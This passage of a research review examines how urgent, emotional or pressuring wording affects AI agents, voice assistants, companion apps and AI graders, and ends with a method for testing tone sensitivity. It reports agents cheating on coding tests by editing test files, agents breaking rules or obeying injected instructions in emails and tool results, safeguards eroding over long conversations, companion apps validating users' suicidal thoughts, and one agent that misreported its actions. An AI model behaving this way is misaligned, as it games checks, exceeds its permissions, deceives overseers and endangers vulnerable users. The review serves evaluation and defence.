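| Qwen3 8B | 5.8% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10.3% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.4% | 8.3% | 6.4% |

Removing the instruction to postpone checks roughly halved the violation rate in the two larger models. The rate was still above the comparison in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The test had almost no chance of finding a significant difference in the two smaller models, because the two openings gave different results on only three of the 52 tasks in each. All three differences were in the expected direction, but three differences would all be in the same direction by chance one time in four.

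The comparison opening isn't neutral either. It asks the agent to review the request calmly and check the necessary procedures, which may have made the agents more careful than a request with no opening would. Urgency probably increases violations somewhat in these models, but the experiment can't separate the effect of an urgent tone from the effect of a request for calm.

On harmless tasks, the promise to take responsibility worked best for the two smaller models, and authority worked best for the largest. Qwen3 8B completed 11.5% of neutral requests but 94.2% of those with the promise. The scoring may explain part of this gap. Kim counted a task as complete only if the agent made the right tool calls or changed the environment in the right way, but one of the harmless tasks asks for a security checklist, which a model could write in its reply without using a tool. Some openings may simply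 have made the small model more likely to use its tools.

If so, urgent wording might increase violations by increasing tool use. That could explain the results for the two smaller models, where urgency increased both violations and the completion of harmless tasks. It doesn't explain the results for the largest, where violations tripled while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 55.1% to 29.5%. Urgency seems to have made that model worse at both, so adding "urgent" to a request may make the result worse.

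Testing several openings also exposed failures on more tasks. In the further experiment, Qwen3 32B broke a rule at least once on 12 of the 52 harmful tasks when the opening invoked authority but told the agent to keep to procedures. With the other three openings, it broke a rule on nine more tasks. Repeating a single opening more times would probably have exposed some of these failures too, but Kim didn't test this.

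### Pressure in coding tasks

Researchers also test pressure with coding tasks that the model can't complete honestly. In Usman's experiment with Qwen 3.5 0.8B, the "pressure" message, which also permitted a shortcut, produced language about shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs. The urgent message did so in three runs and the threatening message in two. The calm message and the other four produced none.

These counts come from a keyword search, and the pressure message itself contained two of the search phrases, so the model could count as taking a shortcut just by repeating them. A stricter measure is whether the code passes the tests the model can see but fails hidden ones. This happened in three runs with the pressure message, one run with a message about seeking the team's approval and none with the other messages.

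A model with 0.8 billion parameters is very weak evidence about the agents people use. The calm message stated outright that the task had no honest general solution, yet the model acknowledged this in only 7 of 20 runs. In a separate comparison, the 2-billion-parameter version did so in 15 of 20 runs with a calm message. Neither model had tools to run code or edit files, and Usman turned off their reasoning and limited each reply to 220 tokens. The experiment shows that wording affects what a very weak model writes about its code, but it doesn't show that pressure would make a capable agent cheat.

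In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested much stronger models with real tools. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted it as cheating if the agent edited the test file or changed its program to fit the faulty test.

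| Model | Episodes with cheating, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 |

The differences between models are far larger than any effect of pressure. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, pressure raised the odds of cheating by a factor of 1.76, but this was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. When they separated the two kinds of pressure, telling the agent about repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% in the three models that cheated at all. A threat of shutdown made no difference, with a rate of 67%. They chose this breakdown after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. A history of failure also gives the agent information, so the increase may not be due to tone alone.

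The threat's lack of effect is consistent with the results of Roth and colleagues, who found that threats of replacement barely changed cheating. Clear rules made more difference in both studies. Instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five models Roth and colleagues tested, but didn't eliminate it. Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification when a test contradicted it and to report the conflict. The agents then didn't cheat in any of the 280 episodes, with or without pressure. This included two added models that had also cheated frequently under the original instructions. Criticism may have mattered in the original tasks partly because the instructions left the agent to decide which goal came first.

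Asking a model about cheating is a poor way to predict whether it will cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but cheated in 86% of the coding episodes. A developer who asks a model whether an angry manager could persuade it to break a rule may get a reassuring answer that doesn't predict what the model would do.

Pressure can also make code worse without any cheating. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 1,055 programming problems with different openings. Openings that made demands and warned of consequences led to slightly less correct code and more security warnings than a neutral request. Flattery had no significant effect on either. On 485 repairs to real software, no opening significantly changed either measure, but these results varied so much between runs that the study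 could easily have missed a small effect. The models wrote their code in a single reply, without tools, so the study doesn't show whether an agent that can run its code would catch the extra mistakes.

### Tone in emails, web pages and tool results

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort their inbox. The agent calls a tool that fetches the messages, and the program adds their text to the input that contains the user's request. One message is from a supplier who sounds frantic about an unpaid invoice. Like the rest of the input, that message affects the model's activations as it chooses its next action, even if the user wrote calmly and never saw the supplier's email.

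If the supplier's email asks the agent to do something, an urgent tone might make the agent more likely to obey. If it doesn't, the tone might still lead the agent to prioritize the invoice or skip a check. Urgency could also make the agent suspicious, because it is a familiar sign of fraud. Most published measurements cover emails and other text that contain an instruction.

Such instructions are already common. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found them on thousands of web pages, mostly copied from a few templates. To find out what tone adds, researchers have to keep the requested action the same and change only the wording around it.

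Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested models on 20 scenarios in which a tool result contained a malicious instruction. GPT-4o mini carried out the instruction in 5 scenarios (25%) when the wording was neutral and in 12 (60%) when it was urgent. The difference is large, but with so few scenarios it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The urgent version changed more than the tone, because it also falsely presented the instruction as an official order. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the urgent version, partly because it often finished without calling the tool that returned it.

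*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found no advantage for urgency in a larger test. The test measured how often text that an agent read planted a false entry in the agent's long-term memory, using 120 attempts per model and wording.

| Model | Plain, explicit request | Urgent request | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.8% | 94.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.2% | 14.2% | 0% |

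Kimi and GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every plain request, so urgency could hardly raise their acceptance rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted plain requests less often, and urgent ones even less often. For these models, whether the text made an explicit request mattered far more than how urgent it sounded. A filter that detected only alarmed language would miss the plain requests, which worked at least as well.

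An attack can work without sounding urgent. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested how email agents respond to phishing, messages that try to trick the recipient into giving away information or clicking a harmful link. Six agents detected every phishing email from public collections and complied with none. Four of them did much worse on emails adapted to each agent's behaviour. In one that deceived Kimi K2.5, the sender sounded friendly rather than alarmed and thanked the recipient before asking for an access token. The adapted emails differed from the public ones in more than tone, so the results don't show how much a friendly manner helped.

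Persuasion has a clearer effect than tone here, as it did for refusals in chat. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), one agent asked another to take a step that the user hadn't authorised. Both versions of the exchange contained the same earlier agreement, request, evidence and permissions, but only one used the agreement as a reason to comply. Qwen3 4B tried to take the step in 96.7% of runs with that appeal, compared with 43.3% without it. This result is for a single small model, but the matched design would suit a study of tone that compared calm and alarmed versions of the same exchange.

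Findings about how agents respond to a user's tone may not apply to a stranger's tone. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents on economic decisions and found that the same rule could lead to different behaviour depending on whether the pressure came from the user, another party or the agent's own goal. Kim's urgent requests all came from the user, whom an agent is supposed to obey. An agent might give less weight to urgency in a stranger's email, or it might respond as if the email came from the user.

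There is even less evidence about emotional text that contains no instruction. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that emotional context can alter aspects of an agent's decisions over a series of steps, even when nobody intends an attack. It is still unknown whether an email or web page can do this to an agent working on someone else's task. Rashidi and *Hidden in Memory* both counted an attack as successful only when the agent followed the planted instruction, so neither set of results would include an agent that paid an invoice unchecked because the supplier sounded desperate.

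## Voice assistants, long conversations and AI graders

Tone can also reach a model through the sound of a voice, build up over a long conversation or appear in work that an AI grader marks. Graders show the largest measured effect, but emotional wording mostly counts against the person who uses it. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of tone on its own in companion apps, where the possible harm is most serious.

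### Emotion in the voice

Some voice assistants turn speech into text and pass the text to an ordinary language model, which never receives the sound. Others feed the sound into the model, so the reply can depend on how the speaker sounds as well as on the words. These models are useful for research on tone because a speaker can say the same sentence angrily or calmly. In writing, changing the tone means changing the wording, which may alter the request.

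Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) took advantage of this in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, which appeared at ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference. They used a speech synthesiser to read the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench in a neutral voice and in five emotions, each at three intensities, keeping the speaker characteristics the same. At least three people checked each of the 8,320 recordings, and the researchers redid any emotional recording if the listeners disagreed about its emotion or intensity. Ten models responded to the recordings, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply gave harmful help. The table's last three columns cover only the emotion that produced each model's highest harmful compliance rate.

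| Model | Written request | Neutral voice | Riskiest emotion | Low intensity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | sadness | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.4% | fear | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.3% | 1.5% | sadness | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.1% | 1.7% | disgust | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | 3.1% | disgust | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
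| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 3.3% | anger | 3.5% | 3.7% | 16.9% |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | 17.5% | sadness | 15.6% | 17.7% | 15.8% |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7% | 34.2% | happiness | 34.6% | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2% | 64.0% | anger | 71.0% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5% | 72.9% | disgust | 88.1% | 72.3% | 82.7% |

No single emotion was risky for every model. Averaged over all ten, the harmful compliance rate was 19.9% with a neutral voice and between 18.9% (fear) and 20.8% (disgust) with an emotional one. The bottom four models in the table account for most of those averages, and they complied so often with a neutral voice that an attacker would hardly need emotion. The other six averaged 1.7% with a neutral voice and between 2.0% and 2.8% with the five emotions. That rise of roughly 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points is about as large as the effect of stressful stories in text.

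Feng and colleagues found that the danger didn't grow steadily with emotional intensity, although they had expected stronger emotion to be more dangerous. Their conclusion that medium intensity often poses the greatest risk is less certain. Five models peaked at medium, two at low and two at high, while one didn't vary. If intensity made no difference, at least five of those nine peaks would still fall at medium about one time in seven. In the clearest result, which doesn't fit the pattern, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave 88 harmful replies to strong anger, compared with 19 to medium anger and 17 to a neutral voice. That gap is far too large to be chance, but it comes from one model and could reflect some other feature of forceful speech.

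The study's other measure counts every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, which exaggerates the danger of speech. On this measure, SALMONN 7B's failures rose from 20% for written requests to 83% for a neutral voice, but harmful help rose only from 24% to 34%. Most of the additional failures were apparently useless replies rather than harmful ones. None of the ten models is current, so the study is weak evidence about the voice assistants people use now.

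A voice assistant can also fail by ignoring emotion that should change its answer. In one task from *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a speaker asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, either neutrally or angrily. The assistant should first try to calm the angry speaker. Other tasks use a child's voice or slurred speech. Leading models usually identified such cues when the researchers asked about them directly, and responded well when the cues appeared in text. But they often answered as usual when they could only hear the cue, even with a reminder that the speaker's manner might matter. The scoring was strict, since a cautious reply earned credit only if it mentioned the cue.

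Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this happens because a model's early layers hold information about how the speaker sounds, but its middle layers, which concentrate on the words, gradually suppress it. That may also be why emotion had so little effect on most of the models that Feng and colleagues tested. This evidence suggests that a manipulator gains little from acting upset, but also that a reply to someone who really is upset may not take their distress into account.

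### Persistence over many turns

A chat model's input normally contains the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. A user who keeps pressing therefore adds to the pressure with every message, and any concession the model has made remains in the input.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how a user's persistence affects three open models. They used two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. The assistant replied 51 times in the longest conversations. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

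| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each rate describes replies at one point in the conversation, so the rates don't fall merely because the user has had more attempts. The figures for the 51st reply come from 2,500 conversations for each model and request. Those for the 6th come from a separate experiment with shorter conversations, in which both sides gave two alternative messages at every turn and the classifier labelled every reply in every branch. The first-reply figures probably rest on only 20 replies each, but the decline is too large for this to matter much.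 The classifier is a bigger concern, because Salmani and Lewis didn't compare its labels with human ones and acknowledge that an increasingly adversarial conversation may influence them. Two requests are also too few to show how common the decline is.

Salmani and Lewis suspect that the history of the conversation is partly responsible. Over time, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. But a mild follow-up question can still serve a harmful goal, and a model that has already complied with a harmful request may be continuing its earlier answer.

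The researchers neither varied nor measured tone, so none of this is evidence about it. The simulated user may have pleaded, flattered or just repeated itself. Other experiments come closer to separating the effect of accumulated text from that of emotion.

A long context can change a model's behaviour even when the context has no particular tone. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put 20 unrelated questions and answers before each question in a test of emotional understanding, with an instruction to ignore them. GPT-OSS 20B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both did substantially worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of interactions from 38 people and found that models tended to agree more when they had this context. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising the measure of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some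 models became more sycophantic even with synthetic context.

Emotional conversations also affect models differently from practical ones of similar length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations that runs from its usual assistant manner towards other characters it can play. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three open models stayed close to their usual manner when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those that moved them furthest.

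The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on this axis, but only about 10% of the change since its previous reply. So the position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. In one example, practical questions brought a model back towards its usual manner after it had been playing a criminal. The effect of an emotional opening may therefore fade once the conversation turns to something else. But a therapy-like conversation differs from a coding one in subject as well as tone, and the position doesn't measure harm. No experiment here changes only the user's tone while keeping the request, the number of turns and the persistence the same.

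According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*, an OpenAI spokesperson said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Discarding the conversation history would be a poor solution, because an earlier message can reveal that a harmless-looking question is dangerous. OpenAI later reported that making better use of earlier context improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others.

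### Companion apps

People use companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI to talk about their feelings, so a filter that removed emotion from their messages, or treated it as a sign of attack, would defeat the purpose of the service. The results on persistence also apply less directly here, because a lonely person who returns every evening isn't trying to wear down a refusal. The danger is that the app will agree with, or encourage, something that puts the user at risk.

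*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps with general chatbots in 960 conversations of 20 turns. The researchers tested three characters on Character.AI, which lets people create their own. A model played six kinds of user, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either having suicidal thoughts or planning to act on them. GPT-5.4 marked harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as validating hopeless beliefs or discouraging human contact.

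| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

These results don't support blaming warmth, although training models to sound warm made them less accurate in other experiments. With users who were having suicidal thoughts, companion apps showed non-judgemental listening only 60% as often as the general chatbots did. Referrals to crisis help differed more, at 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots, so a chatbot can evidently listen sympathetically and still direct someone to help.

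The three Character.AI characters come closest to a test of the product's own tone, because they ran on the same default model. The bully and the best friend sound very different, yet their rates were less than two points apart. The characters also differ in role, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no reason to think that a friendlier or harsher voice would fix the problem.

Recognising a crisis didn't reliably prevent harm either. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. Liao and colleagues can't tell whether the failures come from training, system prompts or product design. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but that review didn't check GPT-5.4's labels. Every simulated user was in crisis, so the study has no calm conversations for comparison. It provides good evidence that some products respond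 dangerously to people in distress, but almost none about how much users' tone contributes.

Two other audits examined how these apps respond to what users disclose. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examined 1,674 simulated dialogues with Replika, which often mirrored or normalised disclosures about self-harm, food restriction and violent fantasies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that, on two companion platforms, the content of the conversation affected the response more than the user's demographics did. In an exploratory comparison, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk, even though gathering more information is most important with these users.

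A service can let users express distress and respond to it. OpenAI (2025) describes a system that detects signs of acute distress in ChatGPT conversations and sends those parts to models the company considers better suited to them. This treats emotion as information about what the user needs, but it works only if the second model gives a better answer.

### Graders and judges

Companies and schools use language models to score essays and compare answers, and researchers use them to mark other models' outputs. The grader's prompt includes the work being graded, so whoever wrote that work also wrote part of the prompt. Confident, flattering or emotional wording might therefore change the grade.

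In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this on current models. They used 150 mathematics and science questions from an existing set, each with two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten each answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its content, length and conclusion. The judges then compared an emotional version of one answer with the plain version of the other.

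Judges sometimes change their minds when they see the same pair again, so the researchers subtracted those changes:

excess = verdicts that change after the rewrite − verdicts that change on a simple repeat

| Judge | Excess changes per 100 verdicts | Preference for the better answer when it is emotional (points) | Preference for the worse answer when it is emotional (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 | −16 | +5 |
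| GPT-4o | 30 | −61 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | −55 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | −60 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | −68 | −1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 35 | −70 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | −77 | −4 |

The five newest judges changed 29% to 38% of their verdicts, nearly always against the emotional answer. They chose the better answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often when it was the emotional one. Making the worse answer emotional changed few verdicts, because the judges already preferred the other answer. Lukassen and colleagues found much the same in typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option without writing any text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

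These are very large effects, but tone may not explain all of them. The better answer was better only because it was clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite can damage both. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed hardly any, which would make sense if some had become much harder to follow. Whether the judges were wrong is also debatable. They were told to consider helpfulness, and an explanation of a price discount that berates the reader is arguably less helpful. Human ratings of the same pairs would help settle this, but the researchers didn't collect any.

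Flattering the grader has a much smaller effect. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to incorrect mathematical solutions and had 14 models score them from 0 to 5. In their detailed results for four models on six sets of questions, flattery raised the average score in 16 of 24 cases, and appeals to pity raised it in only 7. Counting only the cases where the score rose, the average increase was 1.2% for flattery and 0.9% for pity, or about 0.04 of a point on a typical score of 3.6. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the grader, pity lowered the score on all six sets.

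The strongest technique in that study claimed that the grader had approved similar work before, which raised scores by 3.6% on average where it worked. This is a factual claim that would work in any tone. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also gives little reason to fear rhetoric itself. It rated explanations produced by 41 techniques for persuasive language, including flattery, urgency and emotional appeals. The amount of such language had almost no relation to how badly the explanations misled judges that assess images and text.

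Sympathy doesn't always sway a model either. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) describes giving GPT-4o an appeal from a war crimes tribunal and varying how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the precedent was. The model mostly followed precedent, like law students in an earlier experiment and unlike professional judges. The defendant's story is content rather than tone, but people expect such material to stir a judge's feelings.

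Essay graders raise a different concern, because writers may lose marks for a style they didn't choose as a tactic. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing to student work. Both models they tested gave the altered essays significantly different marks, even when told to ignore style. Careful design seems to help. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found that a system for scoring short written answers was generally robust to spelling errors, padding and differences in writing sophistication. Neither study tested emotion directly.

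A manipulator can't easily exploit a grader that gives emotional answers lower scores, because they would have to rewrite a competitor's work. The bias is more likely to hurt people who write anxiously or angrily without meaning to influence anyone. It could also spread to other models, because developers use automated scores as rewards in training. Such a grader would train a chatbot to sound flat, even in conversations where some warmth would be appropriate.

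### Comparing the exposure

The effect sizes below are measurements from different tests, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous product. The columns on the worst consequence and the strength of the evidence are judgements.

| Product | Who can set the tone | Does a person see the result before it takes effect? | Worst likely consequence (judgement) | Measured effect | Evidence about tone (judgement) |
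|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The user; the developer, through the system prompt | Usually, since the user reads the reply | Harmful help, or no answer for someone in distress | Stressful stories raised harmful compliance by 1 point; distress raised needless refusals by 17 points in one small model and 3 in another | Moderate |
| Agents | The user, the developer and strangers whose text the agent reads | Often not | An action that nobody can undo, such as a leak or a payment | Urgent requests raised violations from 5% to 15% in one model, partly by telling it to postpone checks | Weak |
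| Voice assistants | The speaker | Usually, unless the assistant controls devices | Harmful help, or a routine answer to someone who sounds in danger | Emotion raised harmful compliance by about 0.3 to 1.1 points on average in six safer models; strong anger raised it by 14 in one | Moderate for old models, absent for current ones |
| Companion apps and other long conversations | The user; whoever designed the character | The user does, but is also the person at risk | Encouragement of self-harm | None that isolates tone; persistence cut safe replies by 56 to 78 points | Very weak |
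| AI graders | Whoever wrote the work | Often not, when grading is automatic | An unfair grade or rejection | Judges chose the better answer 55 to 77 points less often when it was emotional; flattery raised scores by about 1% where it worked | Moderate, because rewriting may have reduced clarity |

Agents and companion apps look the most exposed, though this judgement is based mainly on what could go wrong. An agent can act on a stranger's alarming email before anyone reads it. A companion app talks to people when they are most vulnerable, and its reply may harm the person reading it. There is little evidence about tone itself in either case, and better experiments could show that the words matter far more than the feeling they convey.

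Graders would rank first by measured effect alone, but their exposure depends heavily on how an organisation uses them. A teacher who reads the essay as well as the automatic grade can correct an unfair mark, but a company that rejects thousands of applications by score may never discover that its grader scored some of them lower because of their tone.

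## How to test a model for sensitivity to tone

A development team can test its own model by sending the same requests in a neutral tone and in several others, then comparing the results for each request. Most published studies of tone lack at least one control, and few cover current models, so the rates they report are a poor guide to how a particular product will behave. The test described here combines the stronger parts of their designs.

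### Writing the requests

Each request needs a neutral version and one version per tone, with the same goal and the same facts. The neutral version should be as long as the emotional ones, because extra text might change the reply whatever its tone. For the question about how long rice keeps, the team could match "I'm so nervous about this" with "I have a question today", which is also five words long. Kuznetsov and colleagues used neutral texts of similar length to their stressful stories for the same reason. Sending the question alone as well shows whether adding any opening changes the reply.

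The team can write ten or twenty openings for each tone, including neutral, and assign them to the requests at random, so that no result depends on a single phrase.

People should then check that the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in the original wording and four others, including a paraphrase, an indirect version and a Chinese translation. A judge model rated 92% of the paraphrases as keeping the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect versions, because the rewriting sometimes turned a request into an abstract question. The same judge also scored the replies, so a single flaw in it could have affected both measurements.

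Human raters avoid that problem. They should judge whether each version asks for the same thing, is equally harmful and conveys the intended tone. Native speakers checked meaning and tone in Kim's Korean study. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined three annotators with automatic similarity scores. Similarity scores alone are risky, since softening one verb can make a request less harmful but barely change the score. If any version of a request fails the check, the team should drop that request from every tone, so that all the tones still cover the same requests.

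Each harmful request also needs a harmless partner on the same topic, in the same tones, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. Zhou, Yao and colleagues included 250 harmless requests and found that rewording led to new refusals for 6% to 18% of them and new harmful help for 5% to 13% of the harmful requests. But the two sets covered different topics, so we can't tell from these figures whether rewording affects both kinds of request equally. Matched pairs could show this and, with enough of them, could also settle whether distress makes Qwen3 8B worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

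### Scoring replies and actions

The judge should see the model's reply with the plain version of the request, even when the model received the emotional one. Otherwise a message that sounds frightened might make the judge more lenient or more severe, and the team would be measuring the judge's sensitivity to tone instead of the model's.

The reply can still have a tone of its own, such as an opening line of sympathy. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies and gave them to eight automatic judges. Sentences that added only tone, such as a disclaimer or an ethical reflection, changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. For the other language-model judges, the figure was 0.6% or less. An error of two percentage points is as large as many of the effects of tone on refusals.

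A token refusal placed before an unchanged harmful reply had a much larger effect, changing 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts. Shorter grading instructions that covered only harmful content cut this to 1.7%. The original instructions already told the judge to grade content and not tone, so teams can't assume that a line like that will work. They should test their judge in the same way, by adding sympathetic or anxious sentences to replies that people have already labelled.

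Judges' verdicts also depend on how their own instructions are worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded the safety policy that judges apply to agents, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. Up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency. The team should therefore fix the grading instructions before the test and use the same ones for every tone. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's constant biases then cancel out when tones are compared. Biases that differ between tones don't cancel, so people should label a sample of replies from each tone, and the team should report the judge's error rates for each tone separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend the same for different methods of attack.

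When testing an agent, a program should check its actions against rules the team wrote in advance. In one of Kim's runs, the agent said in its final reply that it could not carry out the request, but its log showed that it had read a restricted file without the required approval. In another, the agent published a notice and marked it as unreviewed in the tool call. A check of only which tools the agent used would have missed this violation.

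The team should also test every reasoning setting that its product offers. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse as the share rose. That experiment varied training data rather than tone, but reasoning also shrank the largest effects of tone on exam scores. Testing only with reasoning on could therefore miss a problem that appears when a customer turns it off to save money.

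### Three measures

Let $y_{i,t}$ be 1 if request *i* fails in tone *t* and 0 if it doesn't, with *t* = 0 for the neutral version. Failure means real help with a harmful request or no real answer to a harmless one. The team calculates each measure separately for the two kinds. With *n* requests and *k* tones:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_{i,t} - y_{i,0}) \qquad F_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_{i,t} - y_{i,0}| \qquad A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1 \le t \le k} y_{i,t}$$

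The mean paired difference, *D*, shows whether a tone makes failures more common overall. A team needs this measure to find out whether frightened users get fewer answers. *D* can be zero even when tone matters. For example, if distress causes 12 failures and prevents 12 others, the effects cancel out.

The flip share, *F*, counts changes in both directions, so it shows how often tone alters the outcome of a request. But outcomes also change when a model simply runs again. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, reran identical cases with a clinical agent and found that its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They studied changes to a patient's demographic description, but their arithmetic applies to any change of wording:

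expected flips = average flips between reruns + (change in the probability of failure)²

Suppose a tone raises a request's chance of failure from 10% to 20%. The outcome then flips in 26% of comparisons between the two versions, and in an average of 25% of comparisons between reruns of the same version. A flip share close to the rerun rate therefore doesn't show that tone has no effect.

The last measure, *A*, is the share of requests that fail under at least one of *k* tones. It estimates how often a persistent attacker could succeed. As with Panda and Rai's eleven tones, a fair comparison uses *k* neutral paraphrases.

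Rewording alone can raise this measure substantially. In the study by Zhou, Yao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help with 14.9% of the requests in their original wording, and none of the other four wordings had a higher rate. Yet it gave harmful help with 27.8% of the requests in at least one of the five wordings. The researchers hadn't intended any of the wordings to be emotional. For two other models, they also sent the original wording five times and found no additional cases of harmful help, so random variation doesn't explain those models' smaller increases. If the rewordings had also differed in tone, the 13-point rise for Gemini would have looked like an effect of emotion.

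### A worked example

Suppose a team tests ten tones on 500 harmful requests and gets these invented results for the distressed tone.

| | Neutral: model refuses | Neutral: model helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Distressed: model refuses** | 456 | 6 |
| **Distressed: model helps** | 18 | 20 |

The harmful compliance rate is 5.2% in the neutral tone (26 requests) and 7.6% in the distressed tone (38). The mean paired difference is (18 − 6) ÷ 500, or 2.4 points, and the flip share is 24 ÷ 500, or 4.8%.

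McNemar's exact test shows how easily chance could produce a split as uneven as 18 to 6. It ignores the 476 requests that had the same outcome in both tones. If tone made no difference, each of the other 24 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{24}}\sum_{j=0}^{6}\binom{24}{j} \approx 0.023$$

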